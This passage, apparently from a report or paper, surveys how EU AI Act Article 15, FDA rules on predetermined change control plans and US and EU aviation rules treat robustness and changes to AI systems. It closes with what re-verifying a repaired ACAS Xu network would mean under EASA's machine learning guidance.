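Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples. The article does not mention bit flips, but its general wording seems to cover them. It requires an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity but does not require a formal proof.

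These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act leaves most of the detailed requirements for unmanned aircraft to aviation law.

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer generally needs to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts changes that follow a predetermined change control plan the FDA has authorised. The agency's 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test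 them, and assess their benefits and risks. The ordinary rules apply to a change that falls outside the plan or fails its tests. The guidance calls for performance tests with criteria fixed in advance and does not require formal proof.

Aviation rules classify changes mainly by their effect, not by whether the manufacturer planned them. In the United States and the European Union, a change to an aircraft's approved design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as reliability and airworthiness. Any other change is major and needs fuller approval. For airborne software, the US Federal Aviation Administration's Advisory Circular 20-115D calls for analyzing a change's impact to determine what the developer must verify again. The circular accepts formal methods as one way to meet some verification objectives but does not require them.

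The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. This guidance covers models that stay fixed after approval. The agency asks applicants to verify stability and robustness for the trained model and again for the version that will run on the aircraft. Formal methods are one possible way to do this. The guidance is not binding, and in November 2025 the agency began consulting on more formal material. An ACAS Xu team following the concept paper would have to repeat the relevant checks after converting its repaired network to the aircraft's number format, even if it had already proved every property of the trained version.
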